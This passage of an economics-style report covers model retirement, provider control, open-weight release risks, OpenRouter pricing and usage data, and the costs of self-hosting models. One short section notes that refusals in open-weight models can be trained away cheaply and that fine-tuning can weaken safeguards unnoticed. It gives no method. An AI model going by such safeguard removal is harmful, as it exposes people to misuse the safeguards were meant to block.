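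Retirement is slower and much more common. On October 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced the end of the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8, a setting that makes the model answer faster. From November 30, programs that use it will get an error message. Anthropic recommends moving to Opus 5.5. Changing the model's name in a program takes a minute, but the new model will not give the same answers. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort letters, and it made 60 errors in a test on 2,000 of them. A newer model might correct 40 of those errors and make 30 others. That is fewer errors overall, but somebody still has to find the 30 new ones and check what the rest of the program does with them. A company with dozens of such programs faces this work every time a provider retires a model they use. An old word processor, by contrast, keeps working for as long as its owner has a computer that can run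 it.

### Why providers want this control

The best argument for provider control is that it can limit misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a criminal uses such a model through its provider, the provider can watch for signs of an attack and stop it. OpenAI tells developers that it may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a set threshold. Thirty days' notice would make no sense in such a case, which is a fair reason for some of the exceptions in the contracts.

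Providers also have to obey the law. American export controls and sanctions restrict whom they may serve, and a company that ignores an order like the one in June risks severe penalties. Anthropic chose its ownership rule itself, however, and both safety and commercial interest favor the rule, since keeping Chinese companies from learning from Claude's answers also protects Anthropic from competitors. Its willingness to give up revenue suggests that the security argument was sincere, but it would probably have given up some revenue just to hold back its rivals.

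None of this justifies what happened to Windsurf, which nobody accused of misuse. Anthropic was free to choose its customers, as most businesses are, but its choice mattered more because only Anthropic makes Claude and because it had launched a rival to Windsurf's product four months earlier. The game refusals had a legitimate aim, but one company's wording changed the work of everyone who used that tool with that model, including people with a plausible right to continue. The June order shows that governments can use the same dependence, since officials had to instruct only one company to stop two models worldwide.

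Providers could reduce much of this harm without giving up their power to stop attacks. They could announce changes to an agent's instructions, have a person review appeals from the start, and keep old models running for longer. Both companies have also improved matters by making it possible to act against individual users. Providers can still withdraw any of these concessions.

### Weights that nobody can take back

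A user who has downloaded an open-weight model does not need such concessions, because nobody else can suspend the copy, retire it or add two sentences to its instructions. The maker's licence may forbid some uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that these terms are easy to enforce. They cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition.

The same permanence makes dangerous flaws harder to correct. The provider of a closed model can fix one for everybody within hours of discovering it, whereas the maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old files stay in circulation. People can also train the model's refusals away at little cost. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which users weakened a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and ordinary tests often missed the change.

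They also count the benefits of open weights, which allow research that a closed service does not and bring capable tools to people who could not otherwise get them. GitHub recorded nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with strong growth in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. When Özcan and colleagues wrote, in July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. They warned against taking comfort from this, since models were improving quickly and the evidence of harm might come only after an irreversible release. Astra's rating a year later makes the warning more pressing, because open-weight models have tended to match closed ones after a delay. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the delay at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

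They propose releasing models in stages. A developer would first assess what a model could help people do and how well its safeguards hold, and would publish the weights only if it had credible evidence that the risks were manageable. A model that failed this test could still go to a restricted group, much as Mythos Preview did. Security teams would then have some months to fix the flaws the model can find before attackers have a similar model.

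The case for caution is that a provider can later make available a model it wrongly withheld, as with Fable 5's return in July, but cannot take back weights it released by mistake. Delay, however, harms researchers and small companies that have no say in the decision. Developers who sell closed models also have a financial reason to find open ones dangerous, so somebody else would need to judge the risk. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for doing so, and the safety frameworks that developers had published were largely voluntary. One company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and even one such release would make the others' restraint ineffective.

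## What buyers choose on OpenRouter, where open and closed models compete

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones, and their makers cannot take them back, but most paying customers still chose closed models in 2025. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a router whose customers can switch between open and closed models by changing the model name in their code.

### One account for hundreds of models

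A programmer using OpenRouter buys credits and sends every request to the same address in the same format, naming the model to use. OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs the model and passes on that company's price. It earns most of its money from a 5.5% fee on credits, so $100 of tokens costs $105.50. When several companies host the same open-weight model, OpenRouter by default spreads requests among them according to price. The platform had 90 inference providers by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Customers can switch models without a new account, contract or connection, but they still have to check that the new model's answers suit their program.

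OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mainly app developers, many at young companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens. In September 2026, Hermes Agent, an open source agent that runs continuously, used more tokens than any other app and twice as many as Claude Code, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). Large companies often buy directly from a model's maker or through a cloud platform. Programmers with a Claude or ChatGPT subscription have little reason to pay by the token, so OpenRouter's figures leave out most of their use.

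OpenRouter is also small. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates its share of the market at between 0.3% and 1.1% in 2025. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annual revenue at $140 million in July 2026. If that revenue came from a 5.5% fee, customers would be spending about $2.5 billion a year through OpenRouter, less than 4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

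People who choose a router are probably more willing than most to try unfamiliar models, so Nagle and Yue expect open-weight models to have a smaller share elsewhere. Including companies that run such models on their own machines would raise the share, but nobody can count them. Free promotions also distort the token counts. Dataconomy reports that promotions by coding tools increased the total for MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model.

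### A possible saving of $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily token counts and prices from May to September 2025 and matched them to scores from two testing organisations, Artificial Analysis and LMArena. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million input tokens. The average for open-weight models was $0.23, or 87% less. The open-weight models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and 83% as high on coding problems.

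Open-weight models also caught up quickly after each new closed release. They took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

To estimate what customers could save, Nagle and Yue identified "dominated" closed models. They counted a closed model as dominated in a given week if some open-weight model both scored higher on a test and cost less. For example, GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million input tokens and scored 0.67 on GPQA, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 0.75. Nagle and Yue simulated moving customers from every dominated model to a better and cheaper open one, and left customers of other closed models where they were. They repeated the simulation with four tests and three ways of choosing a replacement when several models were better and cheaper.

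The switches would have cut customers' spending by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. A switch can't save more than was spent on the model it replaces, so in the median case at least 70% of spending must have gone to dominated models. Nagle and Yue then applied the median to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, and estimated savings of $24.8 billion.

That last step is the weakest because it assumes that buyers everywhere choose as OpenRouter's customers do. It also relies on a market total of $35.1 billion, which starts from a survey-based estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year and assumes that spending tripled in the second half. If spending had not grown, the saving would be about $12 billion. Nagle and Yue call their totals order-of-magnitude estimates, and their other two methods of sizing the market give higher figures.

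The estimated saving may be too high for two more reasons. Nagle and Yue multiplied tokens by list prices, which ignores the discount on cached input, and cached input makes up most of a coding agent's bill. They also acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, so not all of the saving depends on open weights. When they instead estimated how much more users of open-weight models would have paid for the cheapest equally good closed model, the total across the market was only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

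"Dominated" also refers only to price and a test score. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the dominated models, and people mostly used Claude for programming and related technical work. A model can answer science questions better than Claude and still be worse at navigating a large program. But the finding does show that buyers don't simply compare prices and published scores and take the best offer.

### What a lower price does to use

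Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) had better access to the platform's records for *State of AI*. Some work for OpenRouter and the others for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, without seeing the text of any request. Open-weight models' share of tokens had reached about a third by the end of that period.

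They also plotted each model's total use against the average price customers paid for it. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, so they concluded that demand responds little to price.

The plot cannot show this because it compares different models instead of following one model through a price change. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides the effect of price. Suppose a strong model costs $2 per million tokens, a weak one costs 20 cents, and each sells a trillion tokens a month. Price would seem to make no difference. But if the strong model's maker cut its price to $1, many of the weak model's users might switch to it, and the plot does not show how many.

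Demirer and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model. When they ignored differences between models, a 10% lower price was associated with about 6% more use. When they compared only sellers of the same model on the same day, and allowed for lasting differences between sellers, the same price difference was associated with about 12% more use.

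Even this does not show how many customers Anthropic would gain by cutting Claude's price. Buyers can switch between sellers of the same model more easily than between Claude and DeepSeek, and OpenRouter's software sometimes switches sellers for them. Closed models also had few price changes to study. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

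### Fast turnover and different uses

Customers often switched models in 2025, mostly when new ones came out. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most used models in December had been on the market in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the platform at some point. Open-weight models rose from about 25% of tokens in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programming. Nagle and Yue's figures never exceed 30% for the same summer. Both teams used OpenRouter data, so they must have counted or classified models differently, which is a reason not to give small differences in share much weight.

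New models sometimes drew users mainly from their maker's older models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while competitors' models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected.

Buyers also chose different models for different kinds of work. In late 2025, programmers used models that scored an average of 0.51 on an ability index from 0 to 1, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32. Customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and 17 cents for translation. Nine tenths of all tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best scored above 0.7. For most tasks, then, buyers did not think the strongest model was worth its price.

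Companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Demirer and colleagues studied up to June 2025, switched models less than OpenRouter users. In a given month, more than half used a single model, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their tokens to one. Azure offered models from fewer makers than OpenRouter did, but its customers were probably more like the large companies that provide most of the industry's revenue.

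### Tokens and spending in late 2026

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, about 29 times as many as in the same week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 38% of the tokens. Among the nine most used models, the six Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens and the three American models processed 19 trillion. The other 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine, so these figures don't show either country's full share. They also don't measure open-weight use, because some Chinese companies also sell closed models.

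NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that open-weight models handled most of OpenRouter's tokens in July. The seven leading models that month were all open-weight. In mid-September, a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, was back at the top of OpenRouter's own ranking with 17.4 trillion tokens.

Spending figures are harder to find. Mozilla puts open models at a third of use and 4% of revenue, but Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, traces its analysis to the 100-trillion-token dataset, which ends in 2025. More recent figures come from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway does much the same job as OpenRouter. The table combines figures from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* with a later one from Constellation Research's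 *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

| Vercel's gateway in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Almost 9% |
| August 22 | 62% | Not reported |

In July, customers paid on average about 18% as much per token for open-weight models as for closed ones, up from at most 10% in June. Open-weight models were therefore gaining some higher-priced use as well as volume, though one month is too short to establish a trend. Closed models still accounted for 91% of spending.

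Prices also vary widely among closed models, which an average doesn't show. On GitHub's November price list, a million output tokens cost $40 from Claude Fable 5.2, $10 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 50 cents from GPT-6 Luna. Mozilla estimates that open models typically cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones, a much smaller difference than the 87% that Nagle and Yue found between the averages. Buyers who only want a low price can now find one among closed models.

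### How far behind open-weight models are at coding

The size of the gap depends on the test.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real programs | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.8% | MiniMax M2.5: 80.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, longer tasks on a computer's command line | GPT-5.5: 83.4% | Best open model: 67.9% |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Kimi K3: 57 |
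| Artificial Analysis index, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 53.4 | Kimi K3: 43.8 |

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so its index is better evidence than scores published by a model's maker, but the index covers general ability as well as coding. The company also seems to have changed its tests or scoring over the summer, because Opus 5's score fell from 61 to 50.7 and the score of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 57 to 43.8. Opus 5 stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 4 points to about 7. Harder tests may reveal differences between models that easier tests miss.

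Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max tied with Fable 5.1 for first place in September. The tie shows that a Chinese company has caught up, but not necessarily that an open-weight model has, because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

Kimi K3 beats OpenAI's models at programming the visible part of websites, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's findings. On professional tasks graded by experts, it trails Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of direct comparisons.

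### The cost of a finished task

A buyer wants finished work, so a low price per attempt helps only if enough attempts succeed. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* the chance that it succeeds. If the buyer keeps trying until one works, and each try has the same chance, the average number of attempts is 1/*p* and the average cost is

cost per finished task = *c* / *p*

A model that costs less per attempt stops being cheaper per finished task when its success rate is lower by the same factor as its cost. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with an open-weight model and $3 with a closed one, in line with Mozilla's estimate, and the two succeed as often as the models in the Terminal-Bench comparison. A finished task then costs $1.47 with the open-weight model and $3.60 with the closed one. The open-weight model would remain cheaper until its success rate fell to 27.8%, a third of the closed model's.

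This leaves out the cost of having a person check whether each attempt worked. If each check costs *h*, the cost per finished task becomes (*c* + *h*) / *p*. If the person looks only at failed attempts, that cost falls by *h* for both models, so the break-even point stays the same.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Open-weight model, per finished task | Closed model, per finished task | Success rate below which the cheap model costs more |
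|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.47 | $3.60 | 27.8% |
| $5 | $8.84 | $9.59 | 62.6% |
| $10 | $16.20 | $15.59 | 70.6% |
| $30 | $45.66 | $39.57 | 78.3% |

The two models cost the same when a check costs $7.76, or less than eight minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. A company can therefore be right to pay three times as much for a model that is only moderately better if its engineers read everything the model writes.

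The larger the price gap, the more checking a buyer can pay for and still save money with the cheaper model. The long agent session in the Copilot example cost $17 with Fable 5.2 and 36 cents with GPT-6 Luna. If Fable succeeded nine times in ten and each check took an hour at $60, Luna would be cheaper overall if it succeeded more than about 71% of the time.

The formula unduly favors weak models by assuming that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. A model that fails because a task is too hard for it will probably fail again. A buyer might instead try the cheaper open-weight model once and send its failures to the closed one. Suppose that out of 100 tasks the open-weight model finishes 67.9 on average, and the closed model can finish those and another 15.5. If automatic tests check the work for free, trying the open-weight model first costs $2.35 per finished task, against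 $3.60 for using the closed model throughout. If each check costs more than $3.23, the extra round of checking cancels the saving.

Good automatic tests are therefore most valuable to people who use cheap models. Tests can miss faults, though, and a fault that reaches customers can cost far more than any amount in the table. An attempt can also cost more or less than the price list suggests, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same job.

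### Why buyers pay more

Better results on hard tasks probably explain much of the premium for coding. Programmers on OpenRouter chose more capable models than most other users did. Because code takes effort to check, a few percentage points of reliability matter more to them than to someone asking for a restaurant suggestion, where a mistake is easy to correct. Vercel found a similar pattern in April 2026, when coding agents accounted for 20% of its gateway's tokens and 22% of the cost, while personal assistants accounted for 40% of tokens and 20% of the cost.

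Quality does less to explain why some customers stayed with old, weak closed models. GPT-4o mini, one of the dominated models in Nagle and Yue's data, was never a leading model for difficult work. Habit is a more plausible explanation, because a company with a small bill has little reason to go to the trouble of switching. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in its first month were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. They attribute this to early users building their systems around the first model that could do a particular job. Such a habit would be rational, but retention figures alone can't show whether people stayed for that reason or out of inertia.

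Trust matters most when someone has to answer for a failure. An established provider offers a contract and someone to complain to, and a manager is unlikely to be blamed for choosing a well-known name. Constellation Research reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model in June, when such models already handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. A fairly small group of heavy users may therefore account for much of the growth. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy and control among the reasons other buyers, however, choose open weights.

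Some buyers lack information. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions sent to a Chinese model running on the organisation's own machines. Both beliefs confuse the company that trained a model with the company that runs it. An American inference provider can host DeepSeek's weights without sending anything to DeepSeek. Buyers may still reasonably worry about faults or biases that training left in the weights, which changing the host doesn't fix.

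Concern about Chinese suppliers does not seem to have deterred OpenRouter's American customers much. They sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, three times the share in January, according to platform data reported in Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. The share was under 10% at the start of 2025. Few banks, government suppliers or other cautious buyers use OpenRouter, so the concern may matter much more elsewhere.

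Open-weight models could not have gained so many tokens in a few months of 2026 if distrust or ignorance were permanent obstacles. Spending shifted much less, which fits the idea that buyers move easy work to open-weight models first and keep paying for closed models where mistakes are expensive.

### Whether open-weight models hold down closed models' prices

Competition between inference providers lowers the price of an open-weight model. Sixteen providers on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Several providers also sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but they all charged the same price.

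It is harder to show that open-weight models also make closed ones cheaper. Nagle and Yue think this is likely, because a maker that charges too much risks losing customers to a free alternative. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen sharply. According to Carey, the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to 40 cents in the three years to 2026, and Mozilla attributes most of the drop to open-weight releases. But better chips and more efficient models would have lowered costs anyway, and competition from closed models such as Google's cheap Flash models and OpenAI's Luna would have put pressure on prices even without open weights.

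In 2025, there was little sign that open-weight models were pushing down the prices of the leading closed models. Most of the leading closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4 at nearly the same price as the model before it, although open-weight models had improved a great deal between the two releases. Anthropic and OpenAI lowered some prices in 2026, when open-weight models were gaining ground but the two companies were also competing for the same programmers.

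Competitive pressure is easier to see among cheaper models. In July 2026, Google's share of the tokens that personal assistants used on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half in a month, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. Losing share that quickly gives Google a strong reason to watch DeepSeek's prices. Anthropic, whose models do more of the difficult work, still handled more tokens on the gateway than any other company.

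The cost of a finished task may explain why the two ends differ. In the example with $10 checks, the closed model could cost up to $3.51 an attempt before the open-weight model became the better buy. Halving the open-weight model's price to 50 cents would lower that limit only to $2.90. Raising its success rate from 67.9% to 75% instead would lower the limit to $2.23. So where people check the work, better open-weight models put more pressure on closed prices than cheaper ones do. If checking cost nothing, the limit would be $1.23, and halving the open-weight model's price would halve it.

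The average price per token can fall without any seller cutting prices, if buyers shift to cheaper models. For example, if closed models cost $2 per million tokens and open-weight models cost 20 cents, the average falls from $1.64 to 92 cents when the open-weight share of tokens rises from 20% to 60%.

A better test would track the prices of individual closed models after the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. If those prices fell within weeks, while the prices of closed models without a close open-weight rival stayed the same, competition from open weights would be the most likely cause. Researchers would have to account for new closed models released at the same time and include hidden price cuts, such as larger subscription limits and private discounts. They would also need to know what it costs to serve the models, because a price that falls only as fast as costs doesn't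 change the seller's margin. If a leading maker of open-weight models stopped publishing its weights and closed models of similar ability then became more expensive, that would also be good evidence that the open models had been holding prices down.

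## Running an open-weight model without depending on its maker

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker does later, as long as someone has a machine that can run it. The City University of New York (CUNY) pays hosting companies to run large open-weight models for its staff and students. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, describes running a much smaller model on two of his own machines.

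### Open-weight models at a university

CUNY has about 225,000 degree-seeking students on 25 campuses. The CUNY AI Lab runs nearly all its applications on open-weight models, which in July 2026 included GLM-5.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It rents them through Amazon Bedrock, Cloudflare's AI Gateway and OpenRouter, and can switch suppliers without changing the model.

The CUNY AI Lab's main service is a chat site called the Sandbox. According to the lab's *Tools*, teachers can use it to build assistants around their own course material, and one project, AmigAI, lets learners practise conversational Spanish. The lab also gives people API keys for their own programs and offers transcription and text recognition.

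Cost was a large part of the decision. A $20 subscription for every student would come to $54 million a year. The lab has a fixed, undisclosed budget and limits users' monthly spending. The models it rents cost $0.87 to $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $12 to $30 for the closed models it considered. The lab also wanted to avoid depending on any single AI developer. According to the CUNY AI Lab's *How to use the model registry*, its gateway enforces this by refusing closed models, and it also refuses any service that retains users' data. The one exception in July was the lab's Studios, tools for research and publishing, which still ran on Claude while the lab finished its purchasing process.

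Most CUNY students can't sign up on their own. The CUNY AI Lab's *Request Access* explains that the project is still a pilot, open to everyone at the Graduate Center but to students on other campuses only through a participating class or project. The lab also isn't independent of large technology companies. Amazon supplies part of the service, and the CUNY AI Lab's *About the Lab* lists Amazon's cloud division and Google's charity among the lab's supporters. UC San Diego's *Models* lists some models that run on machines the university manages itself and others that it rents.

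### What fits in a machine's memory

A model runs well only if its weights fit in fast memory. The space they need is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Makers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. The table applies the formula to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, using their model cards. The size of Kimi K3's files comes from iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*.

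| | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Memory at 16 bits per weight | 54 GB | 5,600 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits per weight | 13.5 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Size of an actual 4-bit version | 17 GB | about 1,560 GB |
| Weights used for each token | 27 billion | 104 billion |

The actual files are larger than the calculated size because "4-bit" versions also store scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

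The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing. Three quarters of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers keep a record of fixed size, however long the text. The other 16 layers store two sets of 4 × 256 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is

16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

The typical request in the Claude Code record described earlier had about 154,000 tokens of input, which would take up 10 GB of memory. Text at the model's normal maximum of 262,144 tokens needs 17 GB, as much as the compressed weights. A computer with 24 GB of fast memory can therefore hold the model and a moderately long session, but not one of the maximum length.

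Kimi K3 is far too large to run on any home computer. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 GB of memory, and the weights alone need 12 of them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors. The model uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token, but that fraction changes from token to token, so all the weights have to be accessible.

### What the small model can do

Willison ran the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop with 128 GB of memory and on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from Nvidia. He connected the model to Pi, a coding agent with short instructions, and asked how login worked in Datasette, one of his programs. The model searched through the files and gave an answer he called very solid. It then wrote and tested a working Python program that turned the session record into a readable document.

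The drawback was speed. He got 15 to 30 tokens a second, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 74 and GPT-5.6 Luna 184. The computer reads all 17 GB of weights to write each token, so 20 tokens a second means reading 340 GB every second. By default, the model also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. One drawing took 21 minutes, most of it spent on 22,276 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, a rougher drawing took just over two minutes, but a small web tool that had worked with reasoning put its labels in the wrong place. A technique in which a mechanism that needs less computation predicts several tokens ahead made the model about 72% faster on the Spark.

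Another developer's test, Pedal Assist Coding's *Qwen 3.8* (2026), placed the model's code between that of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's two cheaper models, in quality. Some jobs took 15 to 20 times as long as they would have with Sonnet. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote the program many people use to run models at home, said in a Hacker News comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he had used the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, almost daily for small, mundane tasks.

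Qwen3.8-27B has more trouble with longer jobs. On DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, Alibaba reports a score of 42.2 for it, while Moonshot reports 67.5 for Kimi K3 and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. The companies used different harnesses, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 25 points is large. The previous Qwen model of the same size, only four months older, scored 13.3.

### When buying costs less than renting

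A buyer pays for the machine whether or not anyone uses it. Renting by the token costs nothing when idle. The two cost the same when

millions of tokens per month = (hardware + power + staff, per month) / rental price per million tokens

If a computer that can run Qwen3.8-27B costs $3,600 and lasts three years, and electricity adds $5 a month, running the model costs $105 a month, not counting the owner's time. The hosting company Haimaker's page *Qwen3.8-27B* lists a standard price of $0.40 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens for the same model. At those prices, the long agent session from the Copilot example, with 20 million input and 80,000 output tokens, would cost $8.24, or 41 cents per million tokens. The owner would break even at 256 million tokens a month, or about 13 such sessions.

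That assumes the host charges full price for cached input. If it charged a tenth of that, as Anthropic does at its standard rates, the session would cost $1.40 and the owner would need 75 sessions a month to break even. Few hobbyists run that many, and generating the output alone would take the computer 83 hours at 20 tokens a second. But for someone who already owns a suitable computer, the only extra cost is electricity, at a few cents a session.

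imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* provides figures for organisations. In July 2026 the Belgian research centre ran the same 64 coding tasks on several machines and through several APIs. Caching made an enormous difference there too. A small Qwen model cost $57.67 through Alibaba's API, which gave no discount for cached input, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $2.13 through DeepSeek's.

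imec's most capable setup ran GLM-5.2 on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. The model solved 63.3% of the tasks, about as many as Claude Opus 4.8 with 62.5%. Small models did much worse, and the Qwen model, which had only 3 billion active weights, solved 37.1%. Running the 64 tasks with GLM-5.2 cost $92 through its API. imec's figures imply that the server costs about $360,000, or $6,000 a month over five years, and could complete the whole set 434 times a month if it never stopped. It would therefore pay for itself after 65 sets, at 15% utilisation.

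imec left out power and staff. If the server draws 10 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about $1,100 a month, and half an engineer's time might cost another $8,000. The total of $15,100 raises the break-even point to 164 sets a month, or 38% utilisation.

| Utilisation of the server | Cost of 64 tasks, hardware only | Cost with power and staff | Cost through the GLM-5.2 API |
|---|---|---|---|
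| 100% | $14 | $35 | $92 |
| 38% | $36 | $92 | $92 |
| 25% | $55 | $139 | $92 |
| 15% | $92 | $232 | $92 |

Few companies reach 38% utilisation. imec cites an average of 15% to 22% for servers that run internal developer tools, and at most 25% to 35% for well-run ones. Working hours explain much of this. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) gives a machine running Kimi K2 a capacity of 507 million tokens a month at 800 tokens a second. That is 176 hours, or 22 eight-hour days. A team that kept the machine busy for all those hours would use only 24% of the month.

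The cost per token is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a machine used a quarter as much costs four times as much per token. In Patil's *When "Cheaper" LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, an engineer at the insurance company GEICO measured this effect in about a hundred test runs. With the same processor and model, a token cost up to 36 times as much on a nearly idle machine as on a busy one.

A large organisation can spread the staff cost. If the same half-time engineer looked after four servers, each would break even at about 23% utilisation. Agents that work overnight would also raise utilisation. But a server busy enough to be cheap per task may be unpleasantly slow. GLM-5.2 was already about three times slower than Claude Code when eight people shared the server. Where the rental price is very low, buying hardly ever saves money. imec calculated that four H200 processors running DeepSeek-V4-Flash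 would have to stay 89% busy for five years to cost less than DeepSeek's API, even before counting power and staff.

Organisations can also rent the processors by the hour and switch them off at night. For imec's tasks, this cost less than the API with GLM-5.2 ($71), but more than three times the API price with DeepSeek-V4-Flash ($7.19). CUNY chose to rent by the token, which makes sense for a pilot whose use probably follows the teaching day and the academic year. If the service reached all 25 campuses, the lab would have reason to compare the costs again.

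### What a copy gives its holder

Someone with a copy of the weights can keep using the same version for years, which matters for software that depends on a model's exact behaviour. Willison's *Comments* (2026) gives the example of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that programs can compare passages by meaning. Numbers from different models can't be compared, so when a provider retires a closed embedding model, customers may have to process millions of stored passages again. Willison would still rather pay a host than run an open embedding model himself, because open weights let him move to another host or his own machine if the first host stops offering it.

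Hosts do stop. Doubleword, in *Kimi K2.6*, announced that it had retired that model on October 30, 2026, and recommended GLM 5.3 instead.

Privacy depends on where the model runs. Prompts to a model on a home computer can stay on that machine, while CUNY has to rely on its suppliers' commitment not to keep its prompts. Anyone who has the model's weights can also train it further on private material. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that some companies now build their own models this way.

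A person with the weights still needs to buy or rent chips to run the model, at whatever they cost. imec, for example, ran all its tests on Nvidia hardware because that was what it could easily get. Only the maker can decide whether to publish the next version. The holder can train the old one further, but keeping up with a leading developer would be very expensive.

Running a model well also takes skill. When more than about 48 to 64 people shared some of imec's machines, the output collapsed instead of levelling off, partly because of the software's default settings. Willison had a simpler version of this problem at home, where his program limited the model to 8,192 tokens of text and the model used them all up thinking before it could answer.

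### The same weights on different hosts

A customer who rents an open-weight model usually can't see how the host runs it. The host may compress the weights further, use different software, limit the length of the text or even substitute another model. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics exam 32 times at each of several hosts. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) called some of the differences in results between hosts surprising.

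Moonshot found similar problems with its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many complaints about poor results to wrong settings, but reports that further testing showed "widespread" differences between Moonshot's own service and other companies'. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it benefits if customers distrust other hosts, but it published most of its tests so that anyone could repeat them. The tests include long mathematical answers, which can reveal compression damage that short tests miss, and checks on whether the model calls tools correctly. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

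In *Ventor-QTest*, Tencent researchers Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's official service with six outside hosts of the same model. They sent each service 12 fixed prompts 50 times and recorded how often each possible answer came back. The official service matched its own reference, while all six outside hosts differed from it by more than chance would explain.

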